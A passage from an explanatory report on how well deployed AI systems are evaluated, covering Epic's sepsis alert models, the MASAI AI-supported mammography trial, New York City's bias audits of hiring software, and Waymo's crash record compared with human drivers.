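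Epic replied that the Michigan analysis had left out the tuning that should come before real use. It also said the threshold was low, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that a higher one would reduce false positives. The choice of threshold can't explain the low AUROC, which is calculated across all thresholds. A higher threshold would also have missed more sepsis cases, when the model already missed two-thirds of them. The tuning objection is stronger, since hospitals can retrain the second version on their own records, and that version has scored better.

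Much of the gap came from how each side defined sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. Epic had also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict which cases of sepsis clinicians would recognise, and when. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and left out scores that came too late. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition wasn't the one that mattered to patients.

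### Predictions before treatment

An alarm is most useful when staff haven't yet noticed the problem. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested the first version on 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations and changed only which of its scores they counted. They took an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that staff already suspected sepsis.

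| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before staff ordered any of the tests or treatments | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The same model at the same hospital could therefore look excellent or no better than guessing. In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff had ordered at least one of these tests or treatments before the patient met the criteria. Antibiotics were also one of the model's inputs, so prescribing them could raise the score and set off an alert about a patient the doctor was already treating.

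Part of the fall occurred because early predictions are harder, as the record contains less information. Kamran and colleagues checked this with a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. By this rough comparison, more than half of Epic's fall came from the difficulty of predicting early, and the rest from its reliance on what staff had done. The test may also slightly understate the usefulness of Epic's model, since a doctor who orders a lactate test hasn't necessarily concluded that the patient has sepsis, and an alert soon afterwards could still help.

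Alerts also came late outside Michigan. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) found that the alert gave staff a median warning of 0 minutes. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, in a study of nine hospitals, the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. More patients at those hospitals stand to benefit from a good alarm.

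### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022, built from many small decision trees and designed so that each hospital can retrain it on its own patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports these figures, which come from Epic. Wong, Currey and colleagues followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems after each had switched to the new version. To compare the sites, they set the threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

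| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Rate of sepsis among patients analysed | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts to check for each case in the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

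The new version beat the old one at every site. On the same patients, the original had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 and a predictive value of 7% to 14%. The new version also remained fairly accurate (0.80 to 0.90) when the researchers measured it against the first signs that clinicians had recognised sepsis, so the original's worst fault seems to have been largely fixed.

Staff would still face many false alarms, and the results varied widely between sites. MetroHealth, in Cleveland, had the highest AUROC, but a larger share of the alerts in Oregon were correct because sepsis was more than three times as common there. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught far fewer than 60% of its cases. Wong and colleagues advise every hospital to run its own test.

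Two features of the study may make the model look better than it is. First, on Epic's advice, the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria within an hour of arriving and had no blood count by then, because the model's scores for them are unreliable. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases in Michigan, so the alarm caught about 42% of all cases there (60% of the remaining 70%). Second, the alarm was live, and the definition of sepsis required a culture and antibiotics. If an alert prompted a doctor to order both, it could help the patient meet the definition and so count as a correct prediction. The researchers found no rise in sepsis rates after the switch, which makes a large distortion of this kind less likely.

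The definition can also bias the results in the other direction. A patient whose sepsis went untreated would not count as a case, so a correct alert about that patient would count as a false alarm.

### How the definition and the method of counting change the score

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided the problem of live alerts by running the second version without showing staff the scores at the hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system. The researchers then compared the scores for 198,494 encounters with each of three standard definitions of sepsis.

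| Definition | Main use | Cases | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | Reporting hospital quality | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

The three definitions of sepsis differ in which patients they include and when they date its onset. SEP-1 requires signs of inflammation and failing organs, while Sepsis-3 dates onset to the first culture or dose of antibiotics. None of the three is simply the right one, so an AUROC for sepsis means little unless the definition is reported with it.

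The mix of patients also affects the AUROC. About 68% of the encounters were emergency department visits by people who then went home. Ranking a septic patient above someone with a sprained ankle raises the AUROC, but doctors can do that without software. Among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, the AUROC under Sepsis-3 was 0.75, compared with 0.89 overall.

Dutta and colleagues also repeated the test of predictions made before treatment, and reported no significant loss of accuracy. Their figures support this for most of the comparisons, but under Sepsis-3, the AUROC fell to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate test.

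Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, object to the usual way of reducing hundreds of scores to one result per patient. When they applied this method, they took the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began for patients who developed it, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. The method ignores any false alarm that a septic patient set off days earlier. It also makes the model look better because patients without sepsis had little time to set off a false alarm. Their median stay was only 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis.

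On 31,951 hospitalisations in the Boston area, this method gave an AUROC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. When the researchers checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. The hourly count is closer to what nurses experience, because they receive alerts throughout a shift rather than once per hospital stay. But the 0.62 may be unusually low because the hospitals ran the general version of the model without retraining it. In the two studies of retrained models, scoring each prediction separately gave AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 over 12 hours and 0.84 over eight.

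The choice of method also affects practical advice. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts, for example during the eight hours after the first, and calculate that this would greatly reduce the number of alerts. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated the same rule, the AUROC dropped to 0.53. Patients who later developed sepsis had often set off a false alarm earlier, so the rule suppressed the later, correct alert. A hospital that silences repeat alerts needs to count how many correct ones it suppresses.

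### Why accuracy does not establish benefit

None of these studies of the second version was designed to measure whether fewer patients died. An alert can save a life only if it leads someone to treat the patient sooner and the earlier treatment helps. In the 2021 Michigan study, the model flagged 843 patients with sepsis, but only 183 of them had not received antibiotics in time. The alerts for the other 660 were correct but probably changed little. False alerts can also do harm, because staff may give unnecessary antibiotics or spend time on the wrong patients.

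The outcome evidence for the original version is mixed. Burgin and colleagues, whom Kamran and colleagues cite, found no improvement in how soon patients with sepsis got antibiotics. Cull and colleagues, whose before-and-after study Dutta and colleagues discuss, reported that the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after a hospital introduced alerts based on the model.

The death rate can fall like that even if the alarm saves no one. Suppose a hospital records 1,000 sepsis cases a year and 100 of those patients die. It then introduces an alarm and a campaign about sepsis, and doctors start to record 500 milder cases as sepsis that they would previously have called something else. If ten of those 500 patients die, the death rate falls from 10% to 7.3%, although no deaths were prevented. Dutta and colleagues raise this concern about the 44% figure because the study relied on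 billing codes and the hospital was paying more attention to sepsis at the time.

Comparing patients within the same period avoids that problem, but the groups may differ in other ways. Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022) studied TREWS, a different sepsis alarm, at several hospitals. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alerts a clinician confirmed promptly than among other patients with alerts. But the study did not randomize which alerts were confirmed promptly. Clinicians may have responded faster on well-staffed wards, or when the signs of sepsis were clear and the treatment obvious, and those patients might have done better even without an alarm.

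This is confounding, in which something other than the alarm affects both the response and the outcome. Confounding could also hide a benefit if clinicians responded fastest to the sickest patients. Researchers can adjust only for differences that appear in the records, such as age. Since both groups had alerts, the comparison tests the effect of responding quickly to an alarm rather than the effect of having one.

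A randomised study could settle much of this. In 2022, Tarabichi and colleagues published one that tested whether a sepsis warning system in an emergency department got antibiotics to patients sooner. Such studies become harder to run once hospitals rely on an alarm. Wong and colleagues write that they would ideally have run both versions of Epic's model silently side by side, but the hospitals depended on the alerts to care for patients.

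### The Swedish breast-screening trial

In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Many countries are short of breast radiologists, so health services would like AI to do part of the work. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested one way of doing this at four sites in south-west Sweden. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and the early results.

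The trial included almost everyone who came for screening. Women learned about the study from their invitation letters, and only 172 declined. After each examination, the hospital's image archive randomly assigned the woman to AI-supported reading or the usual reading by two radiologists. It assigned 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022, and the researchers later excluded 19 of them.

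In the AI group, a commercial system called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10, with the scale calibrated so that about a tenth of examinations received each score. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the system also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists were to switch on these marks only after looking at the images themselves. They were to recall any woman in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

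| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Screening detected 29% more cancers in the AI group (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), with almost the same number of false alarms. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings.

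The radiologists knew which group they were reading for because the AI's scores were on their screens, and this may have made them more or less careful. They rolled a die before each session to decide which group to read, so the keenest readers could not choose the AI. The researchers also counted women in the group to which the archive had assigned them, even the 342 whose images the software failed to process, so the result includes some of the software failures that occur in normal use.

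### More cancers found, and cancers missed

Finding more cancers does not always help patients, because some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm, and women with these are treated unnecessarily. Most of the additional cancers in MASAI were small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes. The AI group also had 23 more in situ cancers, which have not invaded the surrounding tissue, but no increase in the lowest-grade ones. This pattern is encouraging, although a tumour's grade alone cannot show whether it would have harmed a particular woman.

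For this reason the trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years. If AI finds dangerous cancers earlier, fewer should appear in the interval. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it.

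The interval cancer rate with AI was 12% lower, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial was designed to show non-inferiority, meaning that the rate with AI-supported reading was not more than 20% higher than with the usual method, a margin fixed in advance. The upper limit of 18% was within that margin, so the trial succeeded, but it did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. The rates correspond to about 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the other, and chance could easily produce a gap of 11. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 1.2 million women to have an 80% chance of confirming a true reduction of this size.

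By contrast, the headline of *MASAI RCT* (2026), from the vendor ScreenPoint Medical, announced a "12% reduction in interval cancer rate using Transpara". *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper from July 2026, repeated the 12% figure but noted that it was not statistically significant. The panel still concluded that AI-supported reading has a place in the future of screening.

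Gommers and colleagues also found that sensitivity was significantly higher with AI, at 80.5% compared with 73.8%, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, or 338 ÷ (338 + 82) for the AI group. Most of the improvement comes from the 76 additional cancers found at screening rather than the 11 fewer interval cancers. Radiologists might have found many of the remaining 65 or so at the next screening round, in which case AI gave those women an earlier diagnosis. Others might never have caused symptoms. The published results can't show how many belong to each group, but later screening rounds would help.

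### What the trial leaves open

MASAI did not measure whether fewer women die of breast cancer. Kristina Lång, the senior researcher, told Live Science in *'A second set of eyes'* that the interval-cancer rate is a very good surrogate for breast cancer deaths. If she is right, the evidence so far is consistent with either a worthwhile benefit or none. It supports the narrower claim that a programme like Sweden's can nearly halve its reading work without a large increase in missed cancers. That may be reason enough to adopt the system where radiologists are scarce.

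The trial tested one version of one product, used with one manufacturer's mammography machines. Fourteen of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience of reading screening images. Less experienced readers might gain more from the AI's marks, or might be less able to overrule them. The trial also cannot separate the effect of the marks from that of the scores, because the AI group had both.

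Researchers have run randomised trials in only some areas of medical AI. MASAI was the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have reported results by January 2026, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, finds that among tasks in which AI flags findings in images or during procedures, the evidence of benefit is strongest for breast screening and colonoscopy, both of which have had randomised trials. Dutta and colleagues write that researchers have reported thousands of sepsis prediction models, but that relatively few studies have shown any effect on patients.

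## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

Hospitals record what happens to their patients, so researchers could check the sepsis alarms and the screening software against those records. Employers that use software to screen job applicants seldom publish comparable records. New York City tried to change this with Local Law 144, which it passed in 2021 and began enforcing in July 2023. The law was the first in any jurisdiction to require independent bias audits of commercial hiring software.

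### What the law requires

The law covers "automated employment decision tools", which use machine learning, statistics or similar methods to score, rank or sort candidates and "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces it. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits "substantially assist or replace" to three situations: the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule a conclusion reached by other means. The law can cover a tool that only screens applications at an early stage, but not one that looks for people who haven't yet applied.

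The law applies to the employer or employment agency that uses the tool, not the company that built it. The employer or agency must have an independent auditor test the tool every year and must post a summary of the results on its website. It must also give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice that it will use the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

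No one is required to act on the audit results. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a list of questions and answers, confirms that an employer may keep using a tool after a bad audit, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The city expected that publicity would lead applicants to avoid employers with poor results and employers to look for fairer tools.

### The impact ratio

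Each audit reports impact ratios. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the selection rate of the group selected most often. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give this example:

| | Applicants | Advanced | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100 | 50 | 50% | 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1.00 |
| Women | 100 | 40 | 40% | 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.80 |

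The women's impact ratio here is exactly 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule, which some of the government toolkits borrowed. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio.

If the tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants. Few employers would set their cutoff exactly at the median. Suppose that 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above it, so the ratio of the women's share to the men's is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 15 of them are men, the ratio at that cutoff is 0.33 (5% ÷ 15%).

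The ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool picks people who can do the job. A program that chose applicants at random from a large pool would have ratios close to 1. A low ratio doesn't prove illegal discrimination, because the employer may be able to show that the tool measures something relevant to the work. To settle either point, an auditor would have to compare scores with later job performance, which the law doesn't require. The law also doesn't require any figures on age or disability.

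### Missing data, small groups and pooling

Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, which came to 116 audits in 44 reports. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, and in several, these applicants far outnumbered the rest.

In the example above, another 20 women might have applied without stating their sex. If the tool rejected all 20, the women's selection rate would be 40 ÷ 120, or 33%, and the impact ratio 0.67. If it advanced all 20, the rate would be 60 ÷ 120, or 50%, and the ratio 1.00. Gerchick and colleagues applied the same method to the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. This is a worst case, since the applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants were distributed like the known ones, the figure fell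 to 28%.

Impact ratios for small groups are unreliable even when the data are complete. In a sample table in the city's rule, the tool advances 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. Advancing one more woman would have raised the ratio to 0.90. Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which avoids this problem but often removes Indigenous applicants from the results.

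An employer can also post an audit based largely on other companies' applicants. It must have contributed its own data or be new to the tool, but the companies need not be hiring for the same kind of job. These invented figures show what can happen:

| | Men advanced | Women advanced | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 450 of 900 | 450 of 900 | 1.00 |
| Employer B | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.40 |
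| Pooled audit | 500 of 1,000 | 470 of 1,000 | 0.94 |

Employer B could lawfully post the 0.94. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer itself. About 16% of the reports used no data from real applicants, only "test data", which the rule allows when there is too little historical data. For at least one of these, the auditor had produced the scores with a random number generator, so the audit gave no evidence about how the hiring software scores applicants.

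### The search for audits

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tried to find out how many employers were publishing bias audits. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined applicant might.

| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
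| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had posted both. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about shops or warehouses. The researchers had also added employers already known to have published audits to the list they sampled from, which would tend to raise the count. Other errors would lower it. The students missed two audits that turned up in a follow-up survey completed by 26 employers, and they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

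The figures don't establish that about 95% of these employers were breaking the law. Some may not use such a tool, and others may use one that the law doesn't cover or have sent their notices by email, as they are allowed to do. An employer might also have posted its audit where nobody could find it, never have heard of the law, be using the tool while still looking for an auditor, or be hiding a bad result. Some of these are breaches and some are not, and an outside observer can't tell which applies.

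The definition of a covered tool makes this worse. Suppose two companies buy the same résumé-scoring software. One gives the score half the weight in its decisions, and the other gives it 30%, with 35% each for experience and an interview. Only the first needs an audit, because the second gives the score less weight than other factors. Each company decides for itself whether it needs an audit, and applicants can't see the weights or formally challenge the decision. Of the 26 employers that completed the survey, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them.

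Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Researchers can count the employers that comply, but they can't count those that don't or calculate a compliance rate, because nobody knows how many employers the law covers.

### Access to data

For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 auditors and other experts during the law's first six months. Interviewees said the calculations were easy but the data was hard to get. The law binds the employer, but the software vendor often holds the records and has no duty to hand them over. Auditors described non-disclosure agreements that blocked access, and one called the vendor the only adversary in the process.

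An auditor who does get the data has a lot of freedom in how to use it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the rules let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that it would be very easy for someone acting in bad faith to pick rows of a client's data that gave "stellar results". Others said auditors still guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, which the city forbids. One client with no data on sex had assumed that half its applicants were women.

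### The Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's first two years of enforcement and found it "ineffective". DCWP relied mainly on complaints, and there were very few. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of them never reached the agency. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer instead. (They work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits.)

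DCWP had also checked 32 companies that had posted audits, and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the way companies had posted the results. Nobody has adjudicated these, but the gap is hard to explain by differences of judgement alone. The 32 companies came from lists that academics and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled. All of them had published something, so the exercise could not uncover employers that had published nothing.

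DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It was unlikely to find such evidence because it mostly waited for complaints from applicants, who could not know whether the law applied. DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, use the city's technical experts and check that employers renew their audits. It declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

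WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency has since gained a bigger budget, more staff, a new research and analytics division and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who has made algorithmic decisions an early priority. Levine has subpoena power, so the agency could find out how much weight an employer gives a score, which outside researchers can't. He spoke at a city council hearing on AI in October 2026, and The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that the city's strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how automated employment decision tools affect employees. Employers still decide, in the first instance, whether their tools are covered.

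### The case for the law

The law's defenders don't claim that it worked perfectly, but they argue that it created the first public record of how hiring software treats different groups, and a trade of people who know how to audit it. One auditor called the law "the first pancake", a bad first attempt that has to come before the good ones. Several auditors told Groves and colleagues that clients had started to document their systems and discuss them with staff. Wright and colleagues, who are otherwise critical, think the law is most likely to help by making employers consider whether they need these tools. One employer told them that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York.

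The posted audits made the analysis of missing data and pooling possible, but they cover little of the hiring market. New York City has many thousands of employers, and by November 2024 only 31 organisations had posted audits. Some of these were software vendors, which had no duty to post them. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. Much of that software may fall outside the law, so these figures don't show how many companies violate it.

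The number of audit reports shows little sign of growing. Of the 44 reports, 25 were from 2023, so at most 19 were from 2024, up to early November. Only 13 of the 2023 reports were followed by a later one. The city keeps no central collection, and some employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address, so the record survives largely because researchers spent hundreds of hours finding and saving the reports. The auditing industry is small, with 11 known firms, three of which produced more than half of the reports.

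The audits that employers publish are probably not typical, either. In the first set that Wright and colleagues analysed, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. But auditors said in interviews that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. On the simplest reading of the law, failing to post costs an employer at most $547,500 a year ($1,500 × 365), while posting a bad ratio could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination suit.

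Gerchick and colleagues later found that 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. Many audits can include such a ratio even if few ratios are that low, because a full audit contains 23 ratios (two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and 14 for combinations). If ratios were independent and 3% of them were below 0.8, an audit with 20 ratios would have a 46% chance of including at least one below 0.8.

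### Measuring the effect on discrimination

If employers with bad results can stop publishing them, a rise in the published ratios is weak evidence that hiring has become fairer. Suppose ten employers post audits, five with a ratio of 0.95 and five with 0.75, for an average of 0.85. The next year, the five with low ratios post nothing. The average rises to 0.95, although no employer has changed its tools or how it treats anyone.

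A better record would start with a fixed list of which employers use which hiring tools. Wright and colleagues suggest that the law cover any system that reduces applicants to a score or ranking, however much weight the employer gives it, and that all audits go into one public collection. Gerchick and colleagues would also record the version of each tool and the period the data come from, and would have employers keep old audits online. If each employer's figures were reported separately, researchers could follow the same tool at the same company from year to year.

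That would show whether the tools' ratios had improved, but not whether discrimination had fallen. An employer might drop a biased tool and go back to recruiters who are more biased. Amsterdam tested its caseworkers and found that they had biases too, but New York doesn't require employers to test the people who would otherwise read the applications. To measure discrimination, researchers would need data from before and after the law on whom the software advanced and whom employers hired, broken down by group and qualifications. They would also need the same data from similar employers the law doesn't cover, since hiring patterns change for many other reasons. If DCWP chose at random which employers to inspect first, researchers could measure the effect of inspection by comparing those employers with the ones not yet inspected.

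Researchers could test for discrimination without employers' cooperation by sending out matched fictitious applications that differ only in the applicant's name, a long-established method. This would be expensive because it would take so many applications. If employers called back 10% of white applicants and 8% of equally qualified Black applicants, and the audits halved that gap, a standard calculation suggests that researchers would need about 105,000 applications to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. They would need about four times as many if they also compared New York with another city. Employers' own files would be a cheaper source, and federal rules already require employers to keep anonymised demographic hiring records.

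## Crash records of driverless cars

Failures of driverless cars are better documented than those of New York's hiring software. Crashes are easy to recognise, and federal rules require companies to report them. Researchers can divide the number of crashes by the distance driven to get a failure rate, then compare it with the rate for human drivers.

Most of the evidence comes from Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Waymo's taxis carry passengers in several American cities with nobody in the driver's seat.

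### The miles needed to settle deaths

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove themselves as safe as human drivers. Traffic then killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in the United States. If a fleet drives n miles without a death, the rule of three puts the upper limit on its death rate at about 3/n. To bring that limit down to the human rate, the fleet needs:

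n = 3 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. If one person died along the way, the cars would need to drive about 435 million miles instead.

Driving 275 million miles without a death would show only that driverless cars are no worse than human drivers. At the human rate, that distance would produce three deaths on average, while cars that were 20% safer would produce 2.4. A single count of deaths isn't enough to distinguish the two rates. Even the safer cars would probably fail the test, because they would have only a 9% chance of driving that far without a death.

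Over 10 billion miles, the expected number of deaths is 109 at the human drivers' rate and 87 at a rate 20% lower. Chance typically moves such counts by about ten, so the difference starts to be detectable. By a standard calculation, a fleet needs somewhat more than 10 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating a 20% improvement, and roughly 2 billion if it halves the death rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish safety in terms of deaths and injuries.

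The death rate for human drivers also changes. Automotive Fleet's *U.S. Traffic Fatalities Decline 2.5% in First Half of 2026* (2026) reports the second-lowest half-year death rate in US history. As human drivers become safer, a driverless fleet needs more miles to show that it is as safe as they are.

### The federal crash-reporting order

Injuries and minor crashes are much more common than deaths, so researchers can use them to assess safety sooner, if someone records them. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, ordered companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. It served the order on 108 companies, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). A company must report a qualifying crash if the automated driving system was on at any time within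 30 seconds of it.

| Version | Main change for driverless cars |
|---|---|
| June 2021 | Serious crashes due within a day; minor ones monthly |
| August 2021 | Nothing of substance |
| 2023 | A five-day deadline for some crashes |
| June 2025 | Serious crashes due within five days; a damage threshold of $1,000 for minor ones; fewer duplicate reports |

NHTSA learns of crashes quickly when a company complies with the order. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed its formal report five days later. NHTSA then opened an investigation.

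But the record depends on what companies choose to report. NHTSA reached a consent order with Cruise, a driverless car company, after it failed to fully report a crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program* criticises the 2025 amendment for doing little about under-reporting. Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep the written account of a crash confidential.

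The most serious gap in these records is mileage. Companies don't have to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. Waymo publishes its driverless miles voluntarily, but other companies publish few figures or none, so outsiders can't convert their crash counts into crashes per mile.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

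Waymo's researchers have published their comparisons with human drivers in a peer-reviewed journal, most recently in 2025, covering 56.7 million driverless miles. On its safety page, Waymo applies the same methods to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. To calculate the human crash rate, it uses police-reported crashes in the counties where it operates, excludes freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It raises the human injury figures to account for the 32% of injury crashes that drivers don't report to the police.

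The counts below are calculated from Waymo's published crash reductions. The intervals use the standard method for counts of rare events, which Waymo also uses for its crash rates.

| Crashes involving | Waymo | Expected at the human rate | Reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | 58 | 95% (85% to 99%) |
| Any reported injury | about 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79% to 85%) |
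| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | about 80 | 437 | 82% (77% to 85%) |

These intervals allow only for chance. They would be wider if they included doubts about the human figures.

Waymo's advantage is largest at intersections, where its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles instead of the expected 404. Waymo also had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians instead of the expected 93. The advantage is much smaller in rear-end collisions (88 instead of 169), which make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

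### An outside check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body, made its own comparison for 2021 to 2024 in the preprint *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers started with 1,692 federal reports from all companies and removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that were not crashes, happened off public roads or occurred while a human was driving, which left 736 crashes.

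Most of these incidents were too minor for a fair comparison with human drivers, who rarely call the police about a scratched bumper. The three researchers read every account and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159, of which 64 involved driverless Waymo cars.

Those 64 crashes happened over about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower (68% to 89%). Waymo cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often, although this figure is based on only two crashes. They were hit from behind 40% less often, but that difference could be due to chance.

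*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the types of crash that driverless and human-driven cars have, which doesn't require mileage data and so allowed it to include every company. Single-vehicle crashes, and crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, made up less than 60% of the share they make up among human-driven cars. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars were hit about eight times as often as they hit another vehicle, whereas human-driven cars hit and were hit equally often. These results cannot show whether driverless cars crash less overall, because a small share of a large total can still be many crashes. They do suggest that the pattern in Waymo's data isn't just a product of how Waymo counts miles.

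It remains unsettled whether driverless cars are involved in fewer fatal crashes than human-driven vehicles. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes involving driverless cars, while human-driven vehicles in their data were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. This rate is higher than 1.09 partly because a fatal collision between two cars counts once for each car. Driverless cars with the same 2.2 rate would still have about a one-in-three chance of covering 50 million miles without a fatal crash.

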